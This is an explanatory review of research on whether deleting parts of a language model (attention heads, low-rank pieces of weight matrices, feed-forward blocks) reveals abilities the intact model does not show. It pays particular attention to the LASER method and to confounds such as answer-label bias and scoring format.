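# Latent capability in language models: can removing components expose an ability the model fails to show?

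## What it means to remove a component, and what a gain could show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers often delete part of a trained model and measure what happens, usually to learn what the part did. In most cases the model gets worse or changes little, but occasionally it gets better at a task without further training. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such cases in three models of about three billion weights each and report one for every pairing of model and task in their results.

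If a model does better on a task after a component is removed, one possible explanation is that it already had the ability and the component prevented it from showing it. A latent capability is an ability whose computation is already in the weights but does not determine the answers of the intact model (the model before any removal). Whether a gain is evidence of a latent capability depends on what the removal does mechanically and on what we count as an ability.

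### From a prompt to an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and then a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

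For our purposes the important fact is how these parts combine. Heads and feed-forward blocks do not overwrite the vector; they add to it. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + attention(norm(x))

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(norm(x′))

where "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size (*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the same update in full notation). The running sum goes by the name of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads inside a layer are additive too. The usual code stacks the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but one can cut this matrix into a block for each head, and the result is the same as if every head had its own output matrix and added its result independently.

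After the last layer, the vector at the last position is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of every head and feed-forward block. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into logits, one score for each token the model could produce next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear, applying it to the output of a single component shows how much that component directly raises or lowers each token's logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

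Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and three components contribute to the logits of two candidate answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Feed-forward block B | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Head C | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Sum, intact model | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Sum without head C | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The intact model answers "Sydney", with a probability of about 73% if "Canberra" is the only other candidate. When head C is deleted, "Canberra" leads with about 82%. The support for "Canberra" comes from head A, which was already active in the intact model. Head C is a suppressing component, meaning that its contribution pushes the output away from the correct answer on this task. Such suppression can be useful on other tasks. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model that fills grids with digits,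 in which some heads lower the logit of any digit already present in a column, as the rules of the puzzle require.

A real deletion has more effects than this subtraction captures. Later layers read the residual stream, so they compute something different once head C is gone, and the rescaling step changes too. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) explains a partial remedy, which is to record where each head attends during a normal run and reuse those attention patterns in the run with the deletion, so that later heads attend to the same positions as before. In that work, deletion gave similar results with and without the reused patterns, but this may not hold elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components clear the stream by writing the negative of what an earlier component wrote. If the earlier component is deleted, the later one may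 go on subtracting something that is no longer there.

### Ways of switching a part off

Ablation means switching off a component while leaving all other weights unchanged. The rest of the model still needs a vector in place of the component's output, so the experimenter has to choose one.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. This choice can change the result. Suppose head C in the table adds 1.5 to "Sydney" and subtracts 0.5 from "Canberra" on an average prompt. Mean ablation then leaves "Canberra" at 2.5 and "Sydney" at 3.0, so the answer is still "Sydney". A researcher would therefore report a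 suppressed ability after zeroing the head but not after mean-ablating it.

A trained model has no reason to treat zero as a neutral value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two effects of replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of what the component had computed about the prompt. Spoofing is the disruption the inserted value causes in later layers, either because it resembles the signal for some other prompt or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the stream. To keep spoofing small, they use a constant fitted by gradient descent to do the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, using sentences that the model should complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, the fitted constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and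 33.0% as much as averages. So most of the damage from zeroing, at least in that test, came from the zeros rather than the missing information. A gain after zeroing could likewise come from the zeros.

Two other kinds of removal come up later. Low-rank ablation removes part of a weight matrix. The matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, called singular directions, each with a strength, and the method drops some of these pieces and keeps the rest. Pruning permanently deletes weights or larger components, usually many at once and by a rule such as "drop the smallest". A mask records which ones are kept and which are deleted.

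Even the plain statement "we zeroed head 7" needs checking. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed values after the layer had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed a slice of the mixture rather than any single head. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects this code assigned to the 144 heads had almost no correlation with the effects of a correct ablation (0.057, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

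### What removal usually does

Removing a single component usually has little effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that when Michel and colleagues (2019) removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early Google language model, one at a time, most turned out to contribute little. But Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing as few as five well-chosen heads could cut scores on the target task by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. When they instead kept those heads and removed most of the others, the model did badly. The heads were necessary for the task but not sufficient, so a drop in scores after an ablation does not by itself show that the ability is located in the removed components.

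Huang zeroed one head at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. For the five heads that mattered most for copying, the average drop was 0.412, which multiplies the word's probability by roughly two thirds. Huang then drew five heads at random, a thousand times, and averaged their single-head effects in the same way. The typical average was a drop of 0.029, or about 3% of the word's probability. The 5th percentile of these averages was −0.033, so in at least one draw in twenty, zeroing a head made the correct word slightly more probable on average, which means that tiny gains are within the ordinary variation between draws.

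A large gain from removing a component is surprising and needs an explanation, but it is possible. Training lowers the average error over an enormous mixture of text, so a component that helps with most of the mixture can still hurt performance on one benchmark.

### Performance, capability and elicitation

Performance is how many answers the model gets right on a particular test, with a particular prompt and marking method. A capability here means a computation that gives right answers across new inputs of the same kind. Elicitation means getting the model to use that computation to produce its output, through a better prompt, extra training or, possibly, removing a component.

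The first distinction, between competence and performance, is an old one in cognitive science. Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to comparisons of people with machines. Performance can fall short of capability for mundane reasons. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot reply in the format a psychological test requires, though the probabilities it gives to the alternative completions may still reveal the relevant competence.

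Performance can also exceed capability, which is the more dangerous mismatch for removal experiments. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in bad light although he has the skill. He may also succeed without it, if he has memorised these particular vases, or if he sorts them by wear and the worn ones happen to be the fakes. Similarly, a model instructed to answer 57 to every question will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the answer changes when something relevant to the task changes (24 + 34 instead of 23 + 34) and stays the same when something irrelevant changes ("plus" instead of the sign). The test is only behavioural, as they admit, and cannot distinguish two computations that agree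 on every input.

Extra training can raise a model's score by eliciting a latent ability or by teaching a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that the model can score equally badly before training in both cases. They propose measuring how much information about the task the training put into the weights. One goes through the training examples in order, takes the model's error on each before it has learned from it, subtracts the finished model's error on fresh examples, and adds up the differences. For example, if a model guesses on its first twenty yes-or-no questions, with an error of one bit each, and then settles at 0.2 bits, it has absorbed 20 × 0.8 = 16 bits. A small total for a large improvement suggests that most of the ability was already there.

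Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar position by a different argument in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives some probability to practically any string of text, so "the model could have produced it" is too weak a standard. They ask instead what the model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. On their account, a better score after training does not by itself show whether the training uncovered a capability or created one. Comparing how different behaviours respond to limited training can help distinguish the two. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 learned to express distress, a behaviour it was already known to have, when training could change only 5% of the adjustable parameters. Two control behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning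 birds in nearly every sentence, needed at least 25%.

### The argument and its weak premises

One can now write the latent-capability claim as an argument.

1. The intact model fails at the task.
2. Removal adds no information to the model.
3. The reduced model succeeds at the task.
4. So the computation that succeeds was already in the intact model's weights.

The argument from deletion is more appealing than the same argument from extra training because training writes new numbers into the weights, while a deletion seems only to remove them. Harding and Sharadin would add a caution about step 4. They count a model with changed weights as a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original. They accept such evidence when the change took very little computing compared with the original training. They have fine-tuning in mind, but the reasoning also applies to a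 small deletion.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks because removing a component can also add information. The replacement value may come from data. An average over prompts from the task contains some information about the task, and fitting a constant by gradient descent is a small amount of training. Choosing what to remove adds information too, since naming five heads out of 144 takes about 29 bits and specifying a mask over millions of weights takes millions. These problems do not defeat the argument when the deletion is small and the gain is broad. But the fact that the experimenters only removed something is not evidence of a latent ability until we know how they found what to remove.

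Premise 3 is the other weak point, because it is about success at the task, but the experimenter observes only a higher score. Suppose head A in the table raises "Canberra" whenever the prompt mentions Australia, whatever the question. Without head C, the model gets the capital right, but it may well also answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's largest city. On a test made up of capitals, this would count as an uncovered ability, and only other kinds of questions would reveal the mistake.

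A reduced model may score higher than the intact one for reasons other than a latent ability. On a test of a few hundred questions, the gain may be sampling noise. If a search tries thousands of removals and uses the same questions to choose the best one and to evaluate it, it will find an apparent improvement even if none of the removals really helps. If the search can use the answer key to pick a separate removal for each question, some reduced model will often give the correct answer by chance. A removal may make the model favour one answer label, such as "yes" or "A", which raises the score if that label is correct more often than the intact model chose it. If the answer key contains errors, a change towards those errors counts as an improvement. The removal may only change the format of the answers to one that the marking program recognises. Finally, a random disturbance of the same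 size might have helped as much, in which case the choice of component does not matter.

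## Cutting small singular components out of weight matrices

Sharma, Ash and Misra started this line of research in December 2023 with *The Truth Is in There*. They replaced one weight matrix of a trained language model with a simplified copy, and the share of factual prompts that the model completed correctly rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. They called the method LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) and argued that it removes noise that had been hiding weakly learned facts, which would mean that it uncovers a latent capability. This explanation is plausible for some of their results, but several others probably come from a change in which answer label the model prefers.

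### Taking a matrix apart

LASER is a form of low-rank ablation, and singular value decomposition supplies the pieces that it keeps or drops. For a weight matrix W, which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, the decomposition is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

Each piece measures how far x points along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that by the strength σᵢ, and adds that much of the direction uᵢ to the output. The strengths, called singular values, are never negative and are listed from largest to smallest. The v directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero.

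Keeping the r strongest pieces and dropping the rest gives the rank-r matrix closest to W, by the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem. Dropping a weak piece can still change the model's behaviour a great deal if typical inputs point strongly along its v direction, or if later layers are sensitive to its u direction.

To see how dropping weak pieces could correct an answer, take the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", where the right answer is "French". Suppose a matrix with only two pieces writes directly to the logits of three words, in the order French, Dutch, the. The numbers are invented. The strong piece has σ₁ = 11 and u₁ = (9, −2, 6)/11, and the weak piece has σ₂ = 5.5 and u₂ = (−2, 9, 6)/11. The two u directions are at right angles, since −18 − 18 + 36 = 0. If x has a length of 1 along both v directions, the logits are:

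| | French | Dutch | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong piece | 9 | −2 | 6 |
| Weak piece | −1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Whole matrix | 8 | 2.5 | 9 |

The strong piece gives "French" when the weak piece is removed, and the weak piece alone gives "Dutch". Together they give "the", because they favor different languages but both also somewhat favor a word that can follow almost any prompt.

The algebra does not guarantee that the strong piece favors the correct answer. If Darrieux's mother tongue had been Dutch, the same cut would have replaced one wrong answer with another. The denoising hypothesis is therefore an empirical claim that, in trained models, the strong pieces of certain matrices favor the correct answer more often than the weak ones do. The example also simplifies the mechanics. LASER usually cuts the first of the two matrices in a feed-forward block, and a nonlinear function follows that matrix,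 so its pieces do not simply add up in the logits.

### Searching for a cut

Three settings define a LASER cut: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the rank to keep. The cut that raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% was (feed-forward input matrix, layer 27, 0.01). The model was GPT-J, which has six billion weights and 28 layers, numbered from 0, so this is the last layer. Keeping 1% of a maximum rank of 4,096 leaves 40 pieces. (A caption in the paper gives 4, which does not match the 1% in its own table.)

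Sharma and colleagues began with all the matrix types in GPT-J and one dataset, CounterFact, which tests facts such as Darrieux's mother tongue. They could cut the attention matrices heavily with little harm or benefit. Cutting the feed-forward matrices did harm in early layers and helped from around layer 20 onwards. For the other tasks they searched only the feed-forward matrices, two in every layer, and tried seven fractions from 0.9 to 0.01, which gives about 400 candidates for GPT-J. They chose the candidate with the highest accuracy on 20% of the questions and measured it on the other 80%.

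This split rules out two rival explanations for the gain: sampling noise and a lucky pick from 400 candidates. CounterFact has 65,757 prompts, which are about 20,000 facts in three phrasings each. Even if we count the three phrasings as a single question, the standard error of the test accuracy is about a quarter of a percentage point, and the gain was 10.9 points. However, the split does not rule out a cut that helps for an uninteresting reason. The two portions share their prompt format, their marking rule and, roughly, their balance of labels, so a cut that exploits any of these on one portion will probably do so on the other.

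### What improved

The full experiments covered eight tasks and three models: GPT-J, Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and RoBERTa, a much smaller model that fills in masked words. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model. Selected results follow, including the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better.

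| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts, open-ended) | GPT-J | 13.1 → 24.0 | 5.78 → 5.05 |
| CounterFact | Llama 2 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 3.61 → 3.49 |
| WikidataQA (facts, open-ended) | GPT-J | 51.8 → 65.9 | 3.52 → 2.86 |
| HotpotQA (harder questions, open-ended) | GPT-J | 19.6 → 19.5 | 3.40 → 3.39 |
| FEVER (is a claim true or false?) | GPT-J | 50.2 → 56.2 | 1.24 → 1.27 |
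| Bios Gender (male or female?) | GPT-J | 70.9 → 97.5 | 3.86 → 4.20 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true or false?) | Llama 2 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 0.95 → 1.04 |
| Epistemic reasoning (does a statement follow?) | GPT-J | 37.1 → 38.3 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| Epistemic reasoning | Llama 2 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 0.78 → 0.73 |

Combining cuts in several layers improved accuracy further. A greedy search that started from the last layer and added cuts one by one brought GPT-J to 29.2% on CounterFact. This figure is described in the text as top-10 accuracy but compared with the 24.0% from a single cut. Outside language, a small transformer that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban went from solving 50.67% of its puzzles to 53%.

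GPT-J's training text, a collection called the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count the passages that mention both the subject of a CounterFact question and its answer. The cut improved GPT-J's answers most on the facts with the fewest such passages. This result fits the idea that the intact model had learned these facts weakly and something stronger was masking them. It fits equally well with the idea that the cut merely suppressed common words like "the". The answer to a rare fact scores only slightly higher than other names, so a common word can easily outscore it.

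They also checked whether the model answers consistently. Among the facts that GPT-J already got right, the share it got right under every phrasing rose by about 24.8 percentage points. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the answers became less sensitive to a change that should not matter, here rewording, which counts in favour of a real capability.

Sharma and colleagues also claim that as the cut deepens, GPT-J gains correct answers without losing any. A random disturbance would gain some answers and lose others, so this is good evidence that the effect is systematic. But it does not favour denoising in particular, because the same pattern would appear if each deeper cut lowered the logit of "the" a little further. However, top-10 accuracy, which counts a question as correct if the answer is among the ten most probable tokens, falls when the cut removes 99.95% of the rank, leaving about two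 pieces.

The cuts made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on the Pile, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after cuts to the input matrices and to 4.9 after cuts to the output matrices. At 5.0, the reduced model gives a typical token about 4% less probability than the original model does. Sharma and colleagues suggest that rescaling the logits might fix this, but they leave the cause open.

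### Are the weak pieces noise?

Sharma and colleagues reversed the experiment to find out what the weak pieces contribute. They took questions that GPT-J got wrong at first and right after the cut, and rebuilt the matrix from the weak pieces alone. The model then often gave a wrong answer of the right kind. It answered "Pakistan" when asked where the film-maker Saeed Akhtar Mirza comes from, and "Portuguese" when asked for the original language of *Hussar Ballad*. With only the strong pieces, it gave the correct answers, "Mumbai" and "Russian". On other questions, the weak pieces produced only a common word such as "the" or "of". As the experimenters added stronger pieces back, the answers shifted towards common words. They concluded that the matrix holds conflicting answers, which combine to produce a generic word when all the pieces are present.

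This fits the worked example, but the choice of questions favors the hypothesis. The small components were bound to look bad on questions that the cut corrected, since removing them fixed the answer. A fairer comparison would include the questions that GPT-J got right before the cut and those it got wrong both before and after it.

Other results in the same paper fit the denoising explanation less well. If the weak pieces were just noise left over from training, we would expect them to lie beyond the matrix's "effective rank", a measure of how many pieces carry appreciable weight. The best cuts go far deeper than that and remove pieces of substantial strength. Deleting the layer completely can also beat the intact model, though it does worse than the low-rank version. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing the layer's effect rather than denoising it, with only the rest depending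 on the pieces that survive the cut.

The improvement may not depend on singular directions. When Sharma and colleagues instead zeroed the individual weights closest to zero in GPT-J's late feed-forward layers, without using the decomposition, the model improved on CounterFact by a similar amount. Anyone who proposes that conflicting answers sit in separate singular directions would have to explain why this much cruder deletion works about as well.

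The best layer to cut also depends on the task. For GPT-J it was layer 27 for both sets of open-ended facts, layer 14 for guessing gender and layer 7 for TruthfulQA, where the best cut kept 80% of the rank. Together with the higher perplexity on ordinary text, this suggests that the deleted components help some predictions and harm others. If so, they are "noise" only for particular tasks, which is a weaker claim than that training left useless components in the matrix.

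Later studies of small singular values support the weaker claim. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) deleted the singular values of transformer matrices a tenth at a time and measured perplexity. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the feed-forward matrices the smallest tenth mattered more than some of the tenths above it. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits. Across ten models, truncation by singular value at 20% of the rank raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than truncation of random directions did. An extra loss of 0.11 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by 0.90, and 1.24 nats multiplies it by 0.29.

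*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports an even more severe failure in small models that had learned algorithms. The experiment decomposed the changes that training had made to each matrix and kept only the largest components. With 50 components per matrix, which captured about 88% of the squared size of the changes, the models still performed at chance. Performance began to recover only with 80 to 100 components.

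None of these experiments repeats LASER. They truncate other matrices, or all the matrices at once, and most measure general prediction instead of one chosen task. But they do rule out the idea that a small singular value means a component is noise. The narrower claim still stands, that in a few late matrices, components with small singular values hurt performance on certain tasks more than they help.

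### When accuracy rises and loss gets worse

In six of the 24 combinations, accuracy and loss both went up, so the reduced model was right more often but gave the right answer less probability on average. All six involve tasks with a short list of permitted labels, where the marking program only checks which label has the highest probability. The loss fell in all nine combinations with open-ended answers.

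GPT-J on Bios Gender is the most striking case. After the cut, its loss rises from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the correct word falls from 2.1% to 1.5%. The scoring only compares the probabilities of "male" and "female". Suppose the intact model reads a woman's biography and gives "male" 3% and "female" 2%, while the cut model gives them 1% and 1.5%. The cut model's answer is scored as correct, even though it gives the correct word a lower probability than the intact model did.

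An accuracy of 97.5% still requires scores that separate men's biographies from women's, but the intact model's scores may have separated them just as well. If those scores were biased towards one of the two words throughout, the model would get many biographies wrong despite having the relevant information, and a cut that removed the bias would look like a new skill. That would be a latent ability of a sort, but adding a constant to one logit could expose it too. The doubt is stronger for FEVER, because GPT-J started at 50.2% and RoBERTa at 50.0%, which is what guessing would give, and GPT-J's loss got slightly worse. A threshold shift is the obvious alternative explanation for every gain on a two-label task.

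The epistemic reasoning result is one of the largest gains for Llama 2, but probably the weakest evidence of all. Before any cut, RoBERTa and GPT-J, two very different models, both scored exactly 37.1%. The simplest explanation is that both gave every question the same label, which was correct for 37.1% of them. Always giving the other label would then score 62.9%. Llama 2 rose from 44.8% to 63.4% after its cut, which is only about eight questions out of 1,600 better than that. It could have made this gain with almost no reasoning about who knows what. Its loss also fell, from 0.78 to 0.73, but shifting probability towards the more common label can lower the loss too.

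There is a similar coincidence on TruthfulQA. RoBERTa scored 56.2% both before and after losing 99% of the rank of a matrix in its first layer, and Llama 2 rose from 50.5% to the same 56.2%. If 56.2% of the proposed answers in the test are false, a model that always replies "false" would get this score.

The evidence from open-ended recall is stronger. GPT-J has to pick the right name from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so a preference for one label cannot produce the gain. A change in answer format might, however, because GPT-J could produce only one token on CounterFact. If it completed "The headquarters of Morr Music is located in" with "the", the marking program counted the answer as wrong, even though GPT-J may have been about to write "the German capital, Berlin". Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens on the same dataset, so starting with "the" lowered its score less, and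 its gain was only 2.0 points.

But GPT-J also gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it could write up to ten tokens. Its top-10 accuracy on CounterFact improved too, which a single generic word in first place would not explain. So the one-token limit probably accounts for only part of the CounterFact gain. A simple control would be to exclude words like "the", "a" and "of" from the intact GPT-J's answers and take the next most probable token. If that alone raised accuracy to 24%, the cut would amount to a penalty on common words.

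### Cheaper searches and newer models

Sharma is also one of the authors of the most direct follow-up. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, set out to make the search cheaper, again with GPT-J and RoBERTa. They count 504 candidate cuts for GPT-J, and LASER tests each of them on a fifth of the dataset. Their shortcut uses calculus to find promising matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix, the effect of slightly increasing one singular value is

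∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

One backward pass through the model on 100 examples gives these numbers for every matrix. For each matrix, Sreeram and colleagues add up the negative values among the twenty weakest components, then search only the five or so matrices with the most negative totals. They read a negative value as a sign that the component should be removed, but by the formula it means that the loss would fall if the component were strengthened. Either a minus sign is missing from the paper, or the score works because it finds matrices to which the loss is sensitive in either direction.

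They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and decomposed each block separately, which adds more possible cuts to the search. With the blocks, the gradient score and only 100 examples for choosing among the cuts, the procedure ran 52 times faster than LASER on average, and its average accuracy on GPT-J was 0.95 points higher.

That average depends entirely on epistemic reasoning, where the fast method scored 62.2% and LASER scored 38.3%. On the other seven tasks, the fast method was about 2.3 points worse on average. Sreeram and colleagues' largest reported improvement over LASER, 24.6 points, comes from the same task, where GPT-J's score rose from 38.3% to 62.9%. A model that always gave the label GPT-J used to avoid would score exactly 62.9%. Five of the seven variants they tried on this task scored between 62.2% and 62.9%. They attribute the jump to noise in the small validation set,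 which misled the original search. A switch to the previously avoided label explains it better, since it also predicts that the scores would stop near 62.9%.

The procedure that ran 52 times faster preserved the gains much better on open-ended facts than on two-label tasks. With it, GPT-J scored 24.2% on CounterFact and 66.5% on WikidataQA, slightly better than with LASER. The Bios Gender score fell from 97.5% to 88.4%, and to 81.0% without the block splitting, because the gradient score did not select the best matrix. The FEVER score fell from 56.2% to 53.3%, and without the splitting it returned to 50.2%. With 100 examples the standard error is five points, so a search can easily miss a gain of six.

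Sreeram and colleagues argue that 100 examples are enough for the other tasks because the cut mostly adapts the model to the format of the prompts and answers, which is the same throughout a dataset. This is quite different from the explanation that the cut recovers rare facts. If they are right, a successful cut is more like a better prompt, in that it elicits what the model already had without showing that the deleted components contained noise.

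LASER found little to gain in attention matrices, but *TensorLLM* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) improved accuracy by compressing all four attention matrices of a layer together, so that the heads share a common set of directions. GPT-J's accuracy on WikidataQA rose from 51.8% to 68.81%, whereas compressing any one of the four matrices alone lowered it. The paper reports improvements for all 12 combinations of model and task tested. The small improvements are hard to interpret because the baseline accuracies match LASER's to the last digit, even though LASER's test set was 80% of each dataset and *TensorLLM*'s was the final 20%.

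Their results also make the division between open-ended tasks and tasks with labels less clear. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 improved from 16.5% to 18.44% while its loss rose from 3.15 to 9.80. The marking program accepts any output that contains the answer, so the score can rise even as the model becomes far worse at predicting the answer. LASER's own open-ended results have no such mismatch, which is a reason to trust them more than this one. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (Elichi and Jbilou, 2026) also compresses several matrices as one object, and saves work by computing only the strongest components instead of the whole decomposition.

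Evidence from newer models is limited. The *LASER* project page reports a gain of five to six points on CounterFact for Microsoft's Phi-1.5, with a warning that improvement is not guaranteed. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) applied LASER to a wider range of models, including Mistral, Qwen2, DeepSeek and Gemma 4. The best cut for Mistral-7B was in layer 20 and kept only 0.5% of the rank, much like the original findings. For Gemma-7B it was in layer 3, so the best layer to cut is not always a late one. This comparison used an epistemic reasoning task, where switching labels can produce most of the gain. A replication on open-ended factual questions would be much more informative.

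LASER also did little to reduce social bias in GPT-J. *Attention Speaks Volumes* (2024) tested it as a baseline on questions that compare two people and reported "very minimal improvements". The experiment cut feed-forward and attention matrices, separately and together, in the layers that seemed responsible for the bias, keeping between 1% and 90% of the rank. It did not search all layers, so cutting matrices in other layers may work better.

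LASER's best-supported finding is that GPT-J recalls more facts when most of the rank of a late feed-forward matrix is removed, often on prompts it had previously answered with a generic word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) traces those generic words to simple associations in the feed-forward layers, such as "the" after "in". Researchers can test this account in small models they train themselves.

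## Small trained models in which harmful weights can be identified

A component that lowers a model's average loss can still hurt it on a single task. Chen, Bruna and Bietti worked out how training produces such a component in a two-layer transformer, using a task they designed (*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*). One block had stored a generic response, which was correct half the time in training. When they deleted the block, the probability of the other response, which the model had to find in the text, rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98.

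### Recall with a generic word in the way

The task imitates a choice that comes up constantly in ordinary text. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a reasonable guess whatever came before, because "to the" is so common. If the text has mentioned Mary, "Mary" may be a better guess, but the model can only produce it by looking back. Chen and colleagues call a prediction that depends only on the last token a distributional association, and one that combines several tokens from the text in-context reasoning. ("Reasoning" is a generous word for copying a name.)

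The artificial version has 65 ordinary characters and one extra token, τ, which stands in for "the". One of the ordinary characters, q, is the trigger. To make a sequence, the experimenters draw a correct answer y at random from the ordinary characters. They then generate 256 characters that follow the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that after every trigger they write y with probability 1 − α and τ with probability α. The sequence ends with a trigger, and the model has to predict what comes next. Because y changes between sequences, the model has to find it in the text, while τ is always the same.

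Chen and colleagues trained the model with α = 0.5. The best possible prediction then gives 50% probability to y and 50% to τ, and the model came close to it. They tested the model with α = 0, so only y counted as correct, and it did much better without its second feed-forward block.

The block is harmful, however, only because τ counts as wrong on the clean test. The intact model gave τ half the probability because τ was the right answer half the time in training. Deleting the block lowers the loss on the clean test from about 0.69 nats to 0.02. On sequences like those in training, it must raise the loss from 0.69 to about 2 nats, because half of them end in τ and the reduced model gives τ a probability of at most 0.02.

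### Why the feed-forward block learns the generic word

In the trained model, first-layer attention adds to each position a record of the previous character. At the final trigger, q, second-layer attention uses these records to find earlier positions that follow a q, skips those that hold τ, and copies y from the others. Researchers call a head that does this an induction head. The second feed-forward block raises the logit of τ in response to the final q. If y has a probability of 0.98 without the block and the other 65 tokens share the rest equally, y leads each of them by about 8 logits, so the block must add about 8 to the logit of τ for it to tie with y.

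To explain why training divides the work this way, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one feed-forward matrix. All its trainable weights start at zero, so it initially gives each of the N + 1 tokens the same probability. A training step then raises a token's logit in proportion to how much more often the token was correct than the model predicted.

The feed-forward matrix receives only the last token, which is always q. Since τ is correct in a fraction α of cases, the push towards τ is about α. Each ordinary token is correct in only (1 − α)/N of cases, slightly less than the model predicted, so its push is weak and negative. With 65 ordinary tokens and α = 0.5, the pushes are about +0.485 and −0.008. Attention begins by averaging over all positions equally, so each token makes up only about 1/N of the input to the value matrix, which determines what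 attention copies. The push from any one token towards τ is therefore only α/N, or 0.008.

Their first theorem makes this precise. Take one training step on m sequences, and let the margin be the logit of τ minus the highest logit of any ordinary token. With probability 1 − δ,

feed-forward margin = η_f · α, with an error of order η_f · √(ln(N/δ)/m)

attention margin ≈ η_v · α/N, with an error that stays small beside it only if m is of order N or more

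where η_f and η_v are the learning rates of the two matrices. The theorem assumes a large vocabulary, long sequences, a fixed α, uniformly distributed characters and token vectors at right angles to one another. The feed-forward matrix can pick up the generic word from a number of sequences that grows only with the logarithm of N. The two-layer model in the experiment behaved accordingly. Within about five steps it gave τ a probability close to 1, and only later did it slowly learn to find y.

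Once the feed-forward matrix gives τ a probability of exactly α, no average error on τ remains for attention to reduce. The remaining error is in predicting which ordinary token comes next. Because y follows most triggers, it appears more often in its own sequence than other characters do, so the value matrix learns to copy each ordinary token to its own logit. After that, concentrating attention on positions just after a trigger lowers the loss. A position that holds τ does not help predict which ordinary token comes next, so it receives less attention.

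Chen and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a single step on the attention weights can produce both preferences. The preference for positions after a trigger is of order 1/N³, and the preference for y over τ at those positions is of order 1/N⁴. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a feed-forward matrix that has already settled on τ, and α of at most about 0.38, so it does not cover their main experiment, which used 0.5. An informal version of the argument in their appendix also depends on τ being rarer in the text than an ordinary token. They note that the result would be reversed if τ were more common, as "the" is in English compared with almost any name. The feed-forward account therefore seems better supported than the attention account.

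Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, extended the theory beyond the first training step. They prove that after enough training the highest feed-forward logit belongs to τ and the highest attention logit to y, for any α between 0 and 1 and almost any distribution of the other words. But they fixed the form of the weight matrices in advance and trained only a few numbers within them, and this form allows the feed-forward matrix to change only the logit of τ. They therefore assumed much of the division of labour between the feed-forward and attention weights. When they trained the matrices freely, the simplified model that Chen and colleagues had analysed did not reach the best possible loss in 2,000 steps, but it did when they changed the feed-forward matrix to take the output of attention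 as input as well.

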